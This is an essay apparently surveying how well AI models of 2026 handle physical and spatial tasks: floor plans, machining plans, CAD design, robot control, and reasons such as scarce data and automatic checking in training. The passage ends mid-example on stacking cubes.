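| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| People | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 |
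| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.419 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.271 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.265 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 |

When the benchmark came out in May 2026, GPT-5.5 led. By late October, Gemini 4 Carbon had matched the human score. A straight line fitted to the successive record scores rises by about 0.04 a month. Even at the start, models counted the rooms correctly about 90% of the time, and good and bad models differed mostly in how they connected the rooms.

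The tie is only approximate, because people drew plans for just 12 of the 50 apartments. If the standard deviation of scores across apartments were 0.2, the average over 12 would have a standard error of about 0.06, and the real human level could easily be 0.5 or 0.65. The 12 apartments may also have been easier or harder than the other 38. Still, the leading model scores close to people, which no model did in May.

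A tied score of 0.586 also means that both sides made many errors, and some errors that would matter to a builder don't affect the score. The task includes the relative sizes of the rooms, but these aren't scored. A mirror image of the right plan gets full marks, although a mirrored bracket or machine part would not fit.

Technical drawing improved over the same months. In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, Gallagher (2026) used experience as an architect to test 13 models. The best models of spring 2026 produced only crude, cartoonish drawings, but with skilled guidance, Claude Opus 5.5 could produce drawings good enough for a building permit, at least for simple buildings. The model started from Gallagher's sketches of a house, so it had less to infer than in Blueprint-Bench 2.

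### Late-2026 models

Models have also become much better at detecting assembly mistakes. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes a test, tracked by the research group Epoch AI, in which a model must find the assembly error in a photograph of IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to about 80% with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In EASI, GPT-5 had been well behind people on four capabilities, one of which was following assembly. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) reports that Google's model scored 87% on ERQA, a set of questions about physical and spatial problems in 3D environments.

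Models apparently still struggle to recognise whether different views show the same place. *普林斯顿大学推出 SSoN 空间智能基准* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report from November, describes Same Space or Not, a new test from Princeton University. The model sees four photographs of interiors and must find the one from a different scene. People were right 83.3% of the time and the best model 39.7%, while most models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The article does not name the models, so the strongest ones of late 2026 may not be among them.

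This result is surprising given the tie on Blueprint-Bench 2, which also requires a model to combine views. One possible reason is that knowing how apartments are usually laid out helps in drawing a floor plan. Bathrooms seldom open into kitchens, for example, and the agent can use the notepad to collect more such patterns. This knowledge is little help in deciding whether two particular photographs fit together. When the Princeton researchers supplied the true camera data, scores improved clearly but stayed below 50%. Training on the task nearly doubled a model's accuracy on rooms it had never seen, so the weakness is at least partly due to a lack of relevant training.

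The newest models have no published scores for several of the other weaknesses. SPACE's results stop in 2024, SpatiaLab's and QuantiPhy's in 2025, and BilliardPhys-Bench's with GPT-5.5. Scores on floor plans and furniture rose quickly, so GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon may no longer be near chance at pointing towards a landmark, but nobody has shown this. Nor has anybody shown whether they still answer from typical values when the evidence in front of them is unusual, as QuantiPhy found earlier models did.

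Most of these tests concern where things are or how they move. Very few concern forces, grip or bending, which matter most for a clamp or a cutter. SpatiaLab has some questions about whether an object is stable, and SiT-Bench has questions about lifting and grasping. In both, the model chooses or writes an answer but never has to carry it out.

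## Planning machining work, designing parts and controlling robots

By November 2026 an agent based on GPT-6 Astra could write machining programs that, in simulation, left 94% of a part's surface within 0.1 mm of the design. However, the simulator ignored clamping and bending, and the best model of early 2025 had made serious mistakes about both when it planned a single brass part. In robot tests, the same model can fail or succeed at the same task depending on how researchers connect it to the robot, so a low score is weak evidence of poor physical judgement.

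### An impossible step for the brass part

Most of the models that Karvonen tested on the brass part from the first section failed before their physical judgement could be tested. Those from OpenAI and Anthropic missed obvious flats and holes or invented holes, so their plans were for the wrong shape. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes described the part accurately enough for its physical judgement to be tested.

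Gemini's usual plan contained an impossible step. The part needs flats and small holes near one end, and a cross-hole through its side near the other. Gemini proposed gripping the part in a collet, a slotted sleeve that tightens round a bar, inside a square block. The machinist would mill the features at the free end, turn the block by 90 degrees in the vice, and then drill the cross-hole. Turning the block brings the correct side of the part to the top, but the collet still covers the place where the cross-hole should go.

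Gemini also didn't account for bending. Misreading the picture can't explain this, because Karvonen's prompt gave the dimensions. The tip's movement grows with the cube of the unsupported length, according to the bending formula in the first section. With the same diameter and sideways push, increasing that length from three diameters, where machinists start to take special care, to ten multiplies the movement by (10/3)³, or about 37.

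When Karvonen pointed out the danger, Gemini suggested a tailstock, a support that presses on the free end of the part. This is the textbook answer for long parts, but according to Karvonen, the pressure can easily bow a brass part this thin, and its end has little room for the support.

Karvonen's own solution is to start with a bar 3/4 of an inch thick for a part 3/16 of an inch thick, and cut it to its final diameter in a single deep pass, working from the free end towards the clamp. Stiffness grows with the fourth power of the diameter, so a bar four times as thick is 4⁴ = 256 times as stiff. The tool always presses where the finished part meets the thick bar, so only thick metal lies between the tool and the clamp. A length ten times the part's diameter is only two and a half times the bar's. A deep cut pushes harder, but even with ten times the force, the thick bar would bend only about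 a twenty-fifth as much as a bar of the part's diameter.

The usual advice is to take several light passes, but the last of those would press on metal that is already thin. The deep pass turns about 94% of the brass into chips, which is acceptable if the alternative is a bent part.

Some of Gemini's other mistakes were smaller but could still ruin the part. For example, it often chose a starter drill so wide that the drill would probably hit a nearby shoulder before its tip had centred the hole.

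These trials are a poor measure of how often models wrote unworkable plans. They used one part, one judge and no scoring scheme, and the newest model tested dates from early 2025.

### Two lathe parts

In 2026, the company Amodo ran a stricter test as a weekend project, which its co-founder Andy describes in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, received engineering drawings of two parts to make on a lathe and had to list the operations in a fixed format. A program then applied 30 to 50 pass/fail checks to each plan, such as whether rough cuts came before finishing cuts and whether the final diameters were within tolerance.

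A plan generally has to pass every check to be useful, because one mistake can spoil everything after it. If a plan has 40 independent checks and the model has a 95% chance of passing each one, it passes all of them only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). Real mistakes come in clusters, so the chance of passing every check would be somewhat higher at the same average score. A few failed checks are also harmless, such as choosing a four-jaw chuck, which holds the part as well as a three-jaw chuck but takes longer to set up.

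No model produced a complete working plan for the harder part. Many answers could not be scored because the models, especially Opus 4.6, seemed to get lost in long reasoning.

The models were better at choosing how to hold the metal than their results on the brass part would suggest. Andy tried to trick them with a bar that was big enough for the part but left only 5 mm for gripping the bar and cutting off the part. Every model rejected it every time. The models also usually put the operations in the right order, aimed for the middle of the permitted range of sizes, and removed the end support before cutting the part free.

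Many of the errors were omissions. Models left out the steps of applying the tailstock or resetting the position readout after cutting the end of the bar flat, although they had used both steps correctly elsewhere. They sometimes confused a 12 mm diameter with an 8 mm one. Most models also tended to stop the outer cut too early. It should run at least 2 mm past the end of the part to leave room for the cutting-off tool.

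Andy then had the models review their own plans with no guidance, a one-sentence reminder of what to check, or 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. None of these reviews raised the scores. Models had repaired infrastructure code with the help of error messages from a tool that had tested the file, but here they got no new information about whether their plans would work.

Two parts is still a very small sample. Both were also lathe parts, so the test does not show whether the models would avoid Gemini's mistake of rotating a part in a vice but leaving the next hole covered.

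### A hundred parts in a simulator

*MillBill* (November 2026), a much larger machining test by researchers at Lomonosov Moscow State University and other institutions, uses 100 parts from a public library of designs. An agent receives design files for the part and the starting block, along with a list of cutters and the limits of the machine. It must write the exact movements of the cutter for each side from which the machine approaches the part. Ninety of the parts must be machined from more than one side.

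A simulator then removes the metal the cutter would pass through and checks points on the design's surface. A point fails if more than 0.1 mm of extra metal remains on it or if the cutter has gone more than 0.1 mm too deep.

| System | Surface within 0.1 mm | Surface cut too deep |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code | 7.9% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0% | 4.8% |
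| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3% | 1.5% |
| MillBill's geometric tools without a language model | 97.0% | 0.8% |
| MillBill with Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 0.5% |

In MillBill, the researchers' system, ordinary geometric software computes the movements and a language model chooses only the operations, cutters and speeds. On its own, Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, scored below the 10.6% that an uncut block of metal scores. Nearly all of its improvement with MillBill came from the geometric software; the model added only about 0.35 percentage points to what the software achieved with a standard plan.

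GPT-6 Astra did well considering that it had a budget of $2 per part and no feedback on its programs, while MillBill could build and test each program up to three times. Limited to one build, MillBill scored 95.6%, and with a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher, at 90.2% to MillBill's 89.3%. The agents that wrote their own code made mistakes mainly in converting coordinates for the sides of the part and in allowing for the size of the tool.

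A score of 94.3% does not mean that 94.3% of the parts were usable. If a plate 100 mm square and 10 mm thick has its only hole, 5 mm in diameter, in the wrong place, the plate is scrap even though more than 99% of its surface is correct.

The simulator also models the part with nothing holding it, so nothing can get in the way of the cutter, and the part never bends or vibrates. A plan with Gemini's impossible clamping step could therefore get full marks if the cutter's movements were right. *MillBill* is good evidence that the best models of late 2026 can handle most of the geometry of machining, but it does not test whether they can choose a clamp or recognise a part that will bend.

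### Designs that have to fit together

Engineers design parts in computer-aided design (CAD) software, and a language model can write a short program that builds the solid shape step by step. Like a Terraform file, this program can run immediately, but even if it runs, it may describe an object that nobody can make or use.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *BenchCAD*, tested models from spring 2026 and earlier on 106 families of industrial parts, such as gears, springs and drills. One test asked numerical questions about a part and supplied either pictures of it or the program that builds it. The best score was 0.587 with pictures and about 0.838 with the program, so the models could get much of the information they missed in the pictures from the code. The best score with pictures was only 0.212 above the benchmark's baseline with blank pictures, which was 0.375.

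When models had to write a program from pictures, they usually got the rough shape right but left out engineering details. A common type of industrial spring has its last turns squeezed together and ground flat so that it can rest on a surface. One model drew an even coil from end to end, which looks like a spring but would not sit properly. Another produced a bolt without a thread.

Training helped, but mainly with familiar parts. The researchers trained a small model, with about 2 billion weights, on their own data. It scored 0.76 at writing programs from pictures, compared with 0.318 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they left ten families of parts out of the training, the small model scored 0.46 on those families, compared with 0.82 when the training included them.

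*BenchCAD* compares shapes but does not test whether anyone could make the parts. *MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, with 106 designs for objects such as chairs, tables and card holders, most of them with several components. Each model received a written specification that listed the components and how they should connect. Software checked whether the program ran, the solids were valid, all the components were present and the joints were of the right type. Another AI model then judged from drawings of the result whether the object would work and seemed stable.

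| Model | Program ran | Valid solids | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 89.6% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.4% | 66.0% | 34.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 58.5% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 56.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.8% | 13.2% | 1.9% |

GPT-6 Astra's programs almost always ran, but only 61 of its 106 designs passed every check. The pattern was the same for infrastructure code, where many more files were valid than correct.

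Even a joint of the right type may not fit together. Suppose a tongue 20.0 mm wide should fit into a slot 20.3 mm wide, leaving a gap of 0.3 mm. GPT-6 Astra's average error in such gaps was 0.33 mm, enough to make the tongue too wide for the slot or to roughly double the gap. The average covers only the joints that the software could find and measure, so the error in the rest may be larger or smaller.

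Nobody built any of the designs, and Dong and colleagues did not test whether a person could assemble the components in any order. A shelf with a peg at each end may fit between two uprights on the screen, yet be impossible to insert once both uprights are fixed to the base. The AI judges also used drawings to decide whether an object would work. In a sample of 20 designs, their scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters (correlations of 0.77 to 0.84), but the human raters were looking at pictures too. The 57.5% is therefore best read as the share of designs that look right in software checks. The share that would work once built could be lower, and could be higher only if the checks rejected some designs that would have worked.

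### The control interface

A model can control a robot by setting the force in every joint, specifying where the robot's hand should go, writing a program that does either, or sending commands to a controller that has already learned to move. The choice of control method can matter as much as the choice of model.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic in July, tested models from five providers on simulated robots. In one test, the model steered a robot arm through 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. It chose one movement at a time, using camera pictures and force sensor readings. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, and the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in about 11 of 200 attempts. But newer models tended to get further before failing, and more of them reached and touched the right object.

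The results were far better when the language models supervised MolmoAct, a neural network trained to turn pictures and instructions directly into arm movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it.

Most of this improvement came from MolmoAct. On the 40 tasks, MolmoAct did better alone than with any of the language models supervising it. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overruled MolmoAct too often. The language models were more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do alone. Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share of its attempts at these, although each model had only 36.

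Two months later, a newer model did much better at direct control. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra control of a simulated two-armed robot on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks. The model chose where each hand should go, and conventional software worked out how to move the joints. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts. None of the 40 specially trained controllers on the public leaderboard did better, although they did not receive the written task descriptions that GPT-6 Astra did. GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts with the same interface, so the interface alone cannot explain GPT-6 Astra's result.

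GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 4% of attempts at the tasks that required precision. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, suspected that the software around the model was causing what looked like a physical weakness. They kept the same model and changed the software one step at a time. The scores in the table include partial credit, and each row also has the changes from the rows above it.

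| Software around GPT-6 Astra | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original version | 29.7 |
| Keeps all earlier pictures, not just the last two sets | 34.7 |
| Stops each movement after about 0.8 seconds for a new look | 38.0 |
| Reports what the grippers are holding more clearly | 39.8 |
| Adds an estimate of how far away things are | 42.4 |
| Lets the model calculate positions with code, without a limit on decisions | 50.3 |

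The smaller steps could be due to chance, because each score comes from only 111 attempts, but the total gain is large. The share of complete successes nearly doubled, from 22.5% to 43.3%, and the score on precision tasks rose from 12.7 to 29.1. The pause after 0.8 seconds helped because the motion-planning software occasionally produced a wild swing of the arm. In the original version, the model did not see the swing until it was over.

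A language model can control a robot better by steering its arm directly than through higher-level commands. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), a post by the AI data company Toloka, compared three ways of using GPT-6 Astra to control a real two-armed robot. In the harder test, the robot had to pick up a named object from among three and put it in the correct one of two containers. It succeeded in 90% of 20 scenes when the model steered the arm from camera images, but in only 30% when it ran a control program that the model had written. The program usually failed on objects with unusual shapes because it had to cover every case in advance. When the model chose from a menu of ready-made movements, using only text descriptions of the scene, the robot succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier test with one object and one container.

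The most abstract of these interfaces, a menu of movements, did worst, perhaps because the model could not see what it was doing. So a trained controller can make up for a model's weakness, but a crude interface can make a model perform below its ability.

### Ten tasks for a humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) tested the newest models on whole-body work, using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised every task five times and could keep the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

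GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 had 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol had 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at three tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. It succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts (44%) at the other seven tasks.

No model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine and left it there, and the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. One possible reason is that piano keys and abacus beads are rigid and always move in the same way, so a model can write a routine during practice and reuse it, while a pile of clothes has a different shape every time and changes shape when the robot grips it. Poor precision alone does not explain these failures, since fitting a part onto a cart also requires precision.

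A fair comparison for a model doing laundry through a robot would be a person working through the same robot and camera, because laundry is easy with human hands. The chore is probably not beyond robots in general. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges when he thought home robots were 15 years away, and that robots were folding laundry within months.

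Real robots are also harder to control than simulated ones. Playground is a start-up that ranks robot controllers across many benchmarks. Its *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by 23 November language models held the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot model. But on the hardest tasks of a benchmark that uses real robots, the top language model finished only one in ten. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115.

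Playground calculates that this model would finish nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continued. Three months of data are a weak basis for such a forecast, but they do show that the September results are already out of date. According to Playground, there was no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but in the next three months the leading system's odds of outscoring a rival on them rose 21-fold.

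Playground also found that robot skill no longer follows coding skill as closely as it did. Among 21 language models, those with better coding scores usually ranked higher at robot control (a correlation of 0.81). But GPT-6.2 Astra ranks much higher than its coding scores would predict, with about nine times the predicted odds of outscoring a rival. Better coding alone therefore does not explain the recent jump in robot skill. Playground suggests that companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots, but its public results cannot confirm this.

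### Judgement, perception, speed and motor control

When a robot drops a plate, its model may have misjudged the grip, misread the picture, reacted too late or been unable to control the fingers. An experimenter can tell these causes apart by supplying one missing ability and checking whether the failure goes away.

Perception was a large part of the problem in Anthropic's study. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor to move over the camera picture, which reported the object at that point and its distance. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%, although the model had learned nothing new about the objects involved. In the *JustRUA* experiments, pictures that showed depth cut the number of times GPT-6 Astra closed the gripper on nothing from 41 to 16 over 42 attempts.

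Depth pictures made little difference in Anthropic's tests, even though they contain similar information. The models were older, and the pictures may have been hard for them to use. Evidently, a model can be given the right information and still need it in a more convenient form.

The effect of speed is easier to isolate because researchers can pause a simulation while the model computes. Berman and colleagues did this because they estimate that a legged robot needs about 83 decisions a second to keep its balance, whereas models without extended reasoning made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Even with the pauses, no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor, so slowness was not the only obstacle. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model at an average of 39.86 seconds each,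 or about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. A model this slow could not make a real robot walk, even if its decisions were good.

In other cases the model evidently identifies the right action but can't carry out the movement. In one RoboDojo task, based on mahjong, the robot must pick the tile that matches the opponent's. Zhang and colleagues observed GPT-6 Astra choosing the correct tile, but it failed the task in all 50 attempts. The best trained controller succeeded 90% of the time. *VICTR* (2026) reports a small trial in which the same model always identified the right objects and what each was for, but physical execution still limited its performance.

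Tasks that involve force are particularly difficult. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) describes a system in which a language model combines a few basic movements, such as grasping and moving to a point. The system never completed a scrubbing task with these movements alone, but it succeeded 57% of the time with a ready-made scrubbing routine. The routine lowers the tool until it senses contact, which the basic movements could not do. The available commands caused the failure, and a person restricted to them would presumably have failed too.

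Within a single project, a model can be good at the software work but poor at physical control. When Anthropic repeated its Project Fetch experiment with a robot dog, it found that Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at the tasks that people had completed. The model still struggled to move a beach ball precisely.

A failure of judgement occurs when a model can see the objects and make the right movement but chooses the wrong one. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report on another robot benchmark, describes an example. A model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When told to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. Its vision and motor control were good enough, and it had lacked only the knowledge of where to hold the pot. This is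 a single demonstration, so it does not show how common such failures are.

Other cases are harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.6 was steering a real robot dog when it noticed a small rubbish bin. It concluded that the way was clear because the bin was to the left of a mark at the centre of the picture. The robot walked into the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. The model may have misjudged how much room the robot's body needed or where the bin was.

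Zhang and colleagues attribute many of GPT-6 Astra's failures on RoboDojo, such as knocking over a tower while reaching for the next block, to weak "physical commonsense". But they concede that they cannot tell from their observations whether the model lacks physical knowledge or has problems with perception or the interface. The later *JustRUA* results support this caution, because much of the weakness disappeared without any change to the model. The remaining failures were mostly specific to one task. They included slipping grasps, accidental knocks, and plans that did not suit the arm, and at least the unsuitable plans sound like poor judgement.

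Planning tests measure judgement better because nothing has to move and the model has no time limit. If the prompt also gives the dimensions, as Karvonen's did, the model's ability to interpret images matters much less. By this standard, the clearest evidence of poor physical judgement is still that a model from early 2025 failed to notice that a long, thin part would bend. In Amodo's test, which used two parts, models from about a year later left out supports and planned cuts badly. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of GPT-6 Astra or any later model. *MillBill* already has 100 parts and a simulator, and its developers plan to add clamping, which would make a large test of this kind possible.

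## Why the two kinds of task differ

*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes how a mid-sized language model was trained to control robot arms without demonstrations. The model practised in simulation, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. It then completed 18 of 30 trials on a real robot it had never controlled before, while the same model without the training completed none.

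This result is relevant to all four usual explanations for why models would be better at infrastructure code than at physical judgement. The first is that people seldom write down physical know-how. The second is that training by trial and error works where a computer can check the result, which favours code. The third is that models perceive scenes poorly, and the fourth is that physical understanding may require a body or a learned model of the world.

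More than one of these four explanations may be true, but they predict different rates of progress on spatial tests, and the record of 2026 best fits the explanation about automatic checks. The size of the gap they try to explain is unknown, because nobody has compared models with both cloud engineers and machinists.

### Know-how that nobody writes down

Language models are trained mainly on text and captioned pictures that people have put online. People seldom write about physical skills, either because most people already have them or because they are hard to describe. A model may therefore state the stiffness of brass correctly but fail to predict how a thin brass part will behave in a vice. This is less of a problem for infrastructure code, because its files, manuals and error messages are all text.

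*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robotics AI company Physical Intelligence, argues that Moravec's paradox is largely a matter of missing data. Nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, and even an expert's advice on playing the violin is only a starting point for practice. The company fine-tuned its own robot model on a set of household challenges, using less than nine hours of new data for most of them, and its robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. An ordinary model that accepts pictures and text, fine-tuned without the company's earlier robot training, failed at all of the challenges.

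In an interview with The Robot Report, the roboticist Ken Goldberg calls the shortage of robot training data a "100,000-year data gap", based on how long a person would need to read the text on the internet.

Gaps in training data can make a model's abilities uneven. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards but failed on a board one move from the solution. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%. The training set probably contained no boards within 20 moves of the solution, since only about one random board in three million is that close.

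But a model can acquire physical skills that nobody has recorded. Tang and colleagues' model, Qwen3.8-27B, had to use camera pictures and its own failures to learn how to reach and grip objects. On LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, training raised its success rate from 1.6% to 74.4%.

Training on recordings of people can work worse than training by practice. π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, learned from demonstrations of every LIBERO task and succeeded in 96.9% of attempts. When researchers gave it a different task in a familiar scene, its success rate fell to 0.75%, because it tended to repeat the task it had learned there. The model that had learned by practice succeeded in 57.4% of such attempts.

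The lack of written know-how therefore matters most where a model cannot practise. Machinists can learn from the parts they spoil, but a model can do so only if it has access to a machine shop or a simulator that reproduces how brass bends.

### Trial and error with automatic checks

Models have improved at mathematics and code partly through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. This requires scoring a huge number of attempts, and people are too slow and expensive to score them all. A program can cheaply check whether code passes its tests, but it can seldom check whether a clamp would have held. If that is right, developers have been able to train models much further on code than on physical work.

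Tang and colleagues used a common form of the method:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task from the same starting point.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, R, of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. The training software compares each reward with the others in the group: A = (R − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the text of attempts with a positive A more probable and the text of those with a negative A less probable. This includes the reasoning as well as the actions.
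5. The cycle repeats with new attempts.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an A of about 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

This makes it hard to start training on difficult tasks. The untrained model succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts at LIBERO's long tasks, so about 3% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. Tang and colleagues therefore began with easier tasks, where the model succeeded about 2% of the time and roughly 15% of groups would contain a success. After 148 rounds of training on the easier tasks, the model succeeded in 39% of attempts at the long tasks, which it had never practised.

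Terraform's checks and a test of the specification could supply the same kind of reward within seconds. The essay *2025 in Review* credits the rapid improvement of coding tools to artificial training data for tasks that a program can check. It predicts that the more people's work overlaps with such data, the more useful they will find models. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on automatic checks a "bottleneck of verifiability".

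The bottleneck may be temporary. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) proposes using the language model itself as the checker, which would extend the method to answers that simple rules can't check. This seems less promising for clamping, because a model that doesn't notice that a part will bend would also be bad at judging plans for holding it.

A better objection is that many physical problems have automatic checks. *Spatial Query Execution as Verifiable Rewards for Multi-step Spatial Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that calculates answers to spatial questions from the geometry of a scene, so nobody has to label them. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) generated random arrangements of objects such as blocks and pulleys in a simulator, turned them into written mechanics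 questions, and rewarded any answer within 5% of the simulator's value.

After about 6,400 of these questions, Qwen2.5-32B's score on 77 International Physics Olympiad mechanics problems rose from 19.8% to 25.2%. That is only about four more problems, but the other four models in the study also improved.

However, the training questions were close to textbook physics. Prabhudesai and colleagues cut their recordings short at sudden jolts, such as a block hitting a pulley or falling off a slope, because the motion then became unpredictable. But a good machining plan has to prevent unexpected collisions.

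### Walking, hammering and simulation

Checking a model's work is useful for training only if the practice tasks resemble the real job. Lee (2026) argues in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that this resemblance largely determines where AI improves quickly. Roboticists call the difference between a simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap.

Lee contrasts walking with hammering. The company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, collecting what it called years of experience in a few hours. The real robot then walked without further changes. The floor is easy to simulate because it doesn't move. A hammer shifts in the hand, so the simulator has to get the forces and friction between them right. If these are slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that works only in the simulator.

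Code and mathematics have almost no gap of this kind. A programming language has exact rules, so a program that works in training will generally work elsewhere. Proofs written in the language Lean are much the same, because a computer can check every step. Lee thinks most office work is more like hammering, because it involves other people, whom nobody can simulate well.

By this argument, training a machinist in *MillBill*'s simulator would be risky, because the simulator has no clamps. The argument also implies that simulators suit only part of infrastructure work, because they can reproduce Terraform's rules but can't easily reproduce a company's customers or the undocumented habits of its staff. Beckett makes a similar point about live systems.

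Lee's hammer example is weaker evidence than it seems. The clip in the article comes from a 2017 study and shows a simulated hand that learned by trial and error to hold a simulated hammer awkwardly. It does not show that grip failing on a real robot.

Lee also doubts that simulation is good enough to train robots to handle objects, as opposed to running or dancing. Less than three weeks later, Tang and colleagues reported that their model had learned in simulation to lift objects and to push blocks into a row with a set square, and that it did both on the real robot. This shows that Lee was slightly wrong about which tasks simulation can teach, but not that it can teach them all. The objects in the tests needed little force, and with only 30 trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The method has not been tested on Lee's harder examples, such as folding a T-shirt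 or painting a wall.

The hardware also affects how accurate a model needs to be. *Fifty Failures a Day*, an essay on robotics, argues that walking transferred to real robots first because a robot whose feet give under load does not need a perfect model of the ground. A new robot hand from the company 1X has fingers that also give, which lets it correct for some of a simulator's errors. A steel vice does not give, so a plan that is slightly wrong about its grip can spoil the part.

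### A theory of uneven training

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, express mathematically the idea that training favours some abilities over others. They estimate how much each training step changes each ability, and define an ability's share as its fraction of the total change. They argue that if a few abilities keep getting most of the change, the gains will be uneven. With a fixed amount of training, a larger share for one ability also lowers the gains that the theory can guarantee for the rest.

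The claim about uneven gains nearly follows from the definition of a share, and it assumes that training steps make no ability worse. The proof also has a gap, because it works only if a step of a given size always produces about the same total change. Otherwise, training that favours one ability early and another later can leave both with equal gains.

The theory does not predict which abilities training will neglect, and Shu and Wei did not test it on a real model. Under the theory, abilities can also help each other, so learning one need not weaken another. Tang and colleagues' model, for example, showed no measurable loss on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision after its robot training.

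### Errors in reading a scene

A physical problem often comes as a picture, while a network is described in text. A model that misreads the picture will usually give a wrong answer even if it reasons perfectly, so poor perception alone could cause much of the gap. The robot tests partly support this, since one model succeeded far more often with a cursor that named objects and gave their distance.

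Recent models still misread some simple scenes. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of horses pulling ploughs and asks whether the chains are carrying the load. The chains are taut, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that they were slack. All three models also answered that a library shelf had no room for two more books, when it did. Elorian picked these examples to introduce its benchmark, so they do not show how common such errors are.

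Training a model to make better use of what it already sees may fix part of the problem. 母 (2026) reports in *9B具身模型六项评测超过GPT-6 Astra，大晓机器人发布新基模* that a Chinese robotics company trained a small model to find objects, free space and places to grip. The company left the part of the network that encodes pictures unchanged and trained only the language part. As the training set grew from 260,000 examples to about a million, the model's average score on seven public tests rose from 69.3 to 74.5, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 73.7.

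The picture encoder stayed the same, so its output must already have contained the information behind the improvement. The gains came mainly from new scenes and new kinds of spatial relation, while more examples of the kinds already in the training set added less than a point. The model's apparent weakness in vision was therefore partly due to a lack of variety in its training examples.

Poor perception cannot explain failures on problems without pictures, such as the text-only spatial test on which people outscored the best model by 15 points. *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, by Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, provides an even clearer case. Models were asked to build structures from cubes with a simulated robot arm. They received the exact position of every cube as text, and the simulator checked the result.

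In one task, three cubes with 4 cm sides had to form a T, with two side by side on top of the third. The centres of the upper cubes are 2 cm either side of the middle, exactly above the edges of the lower cube, so each is about to tip. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners are 4/√2 ≈ 2.8 cm from its centre and two of them then reach 0.8 cm past the centres of the upper cubes.

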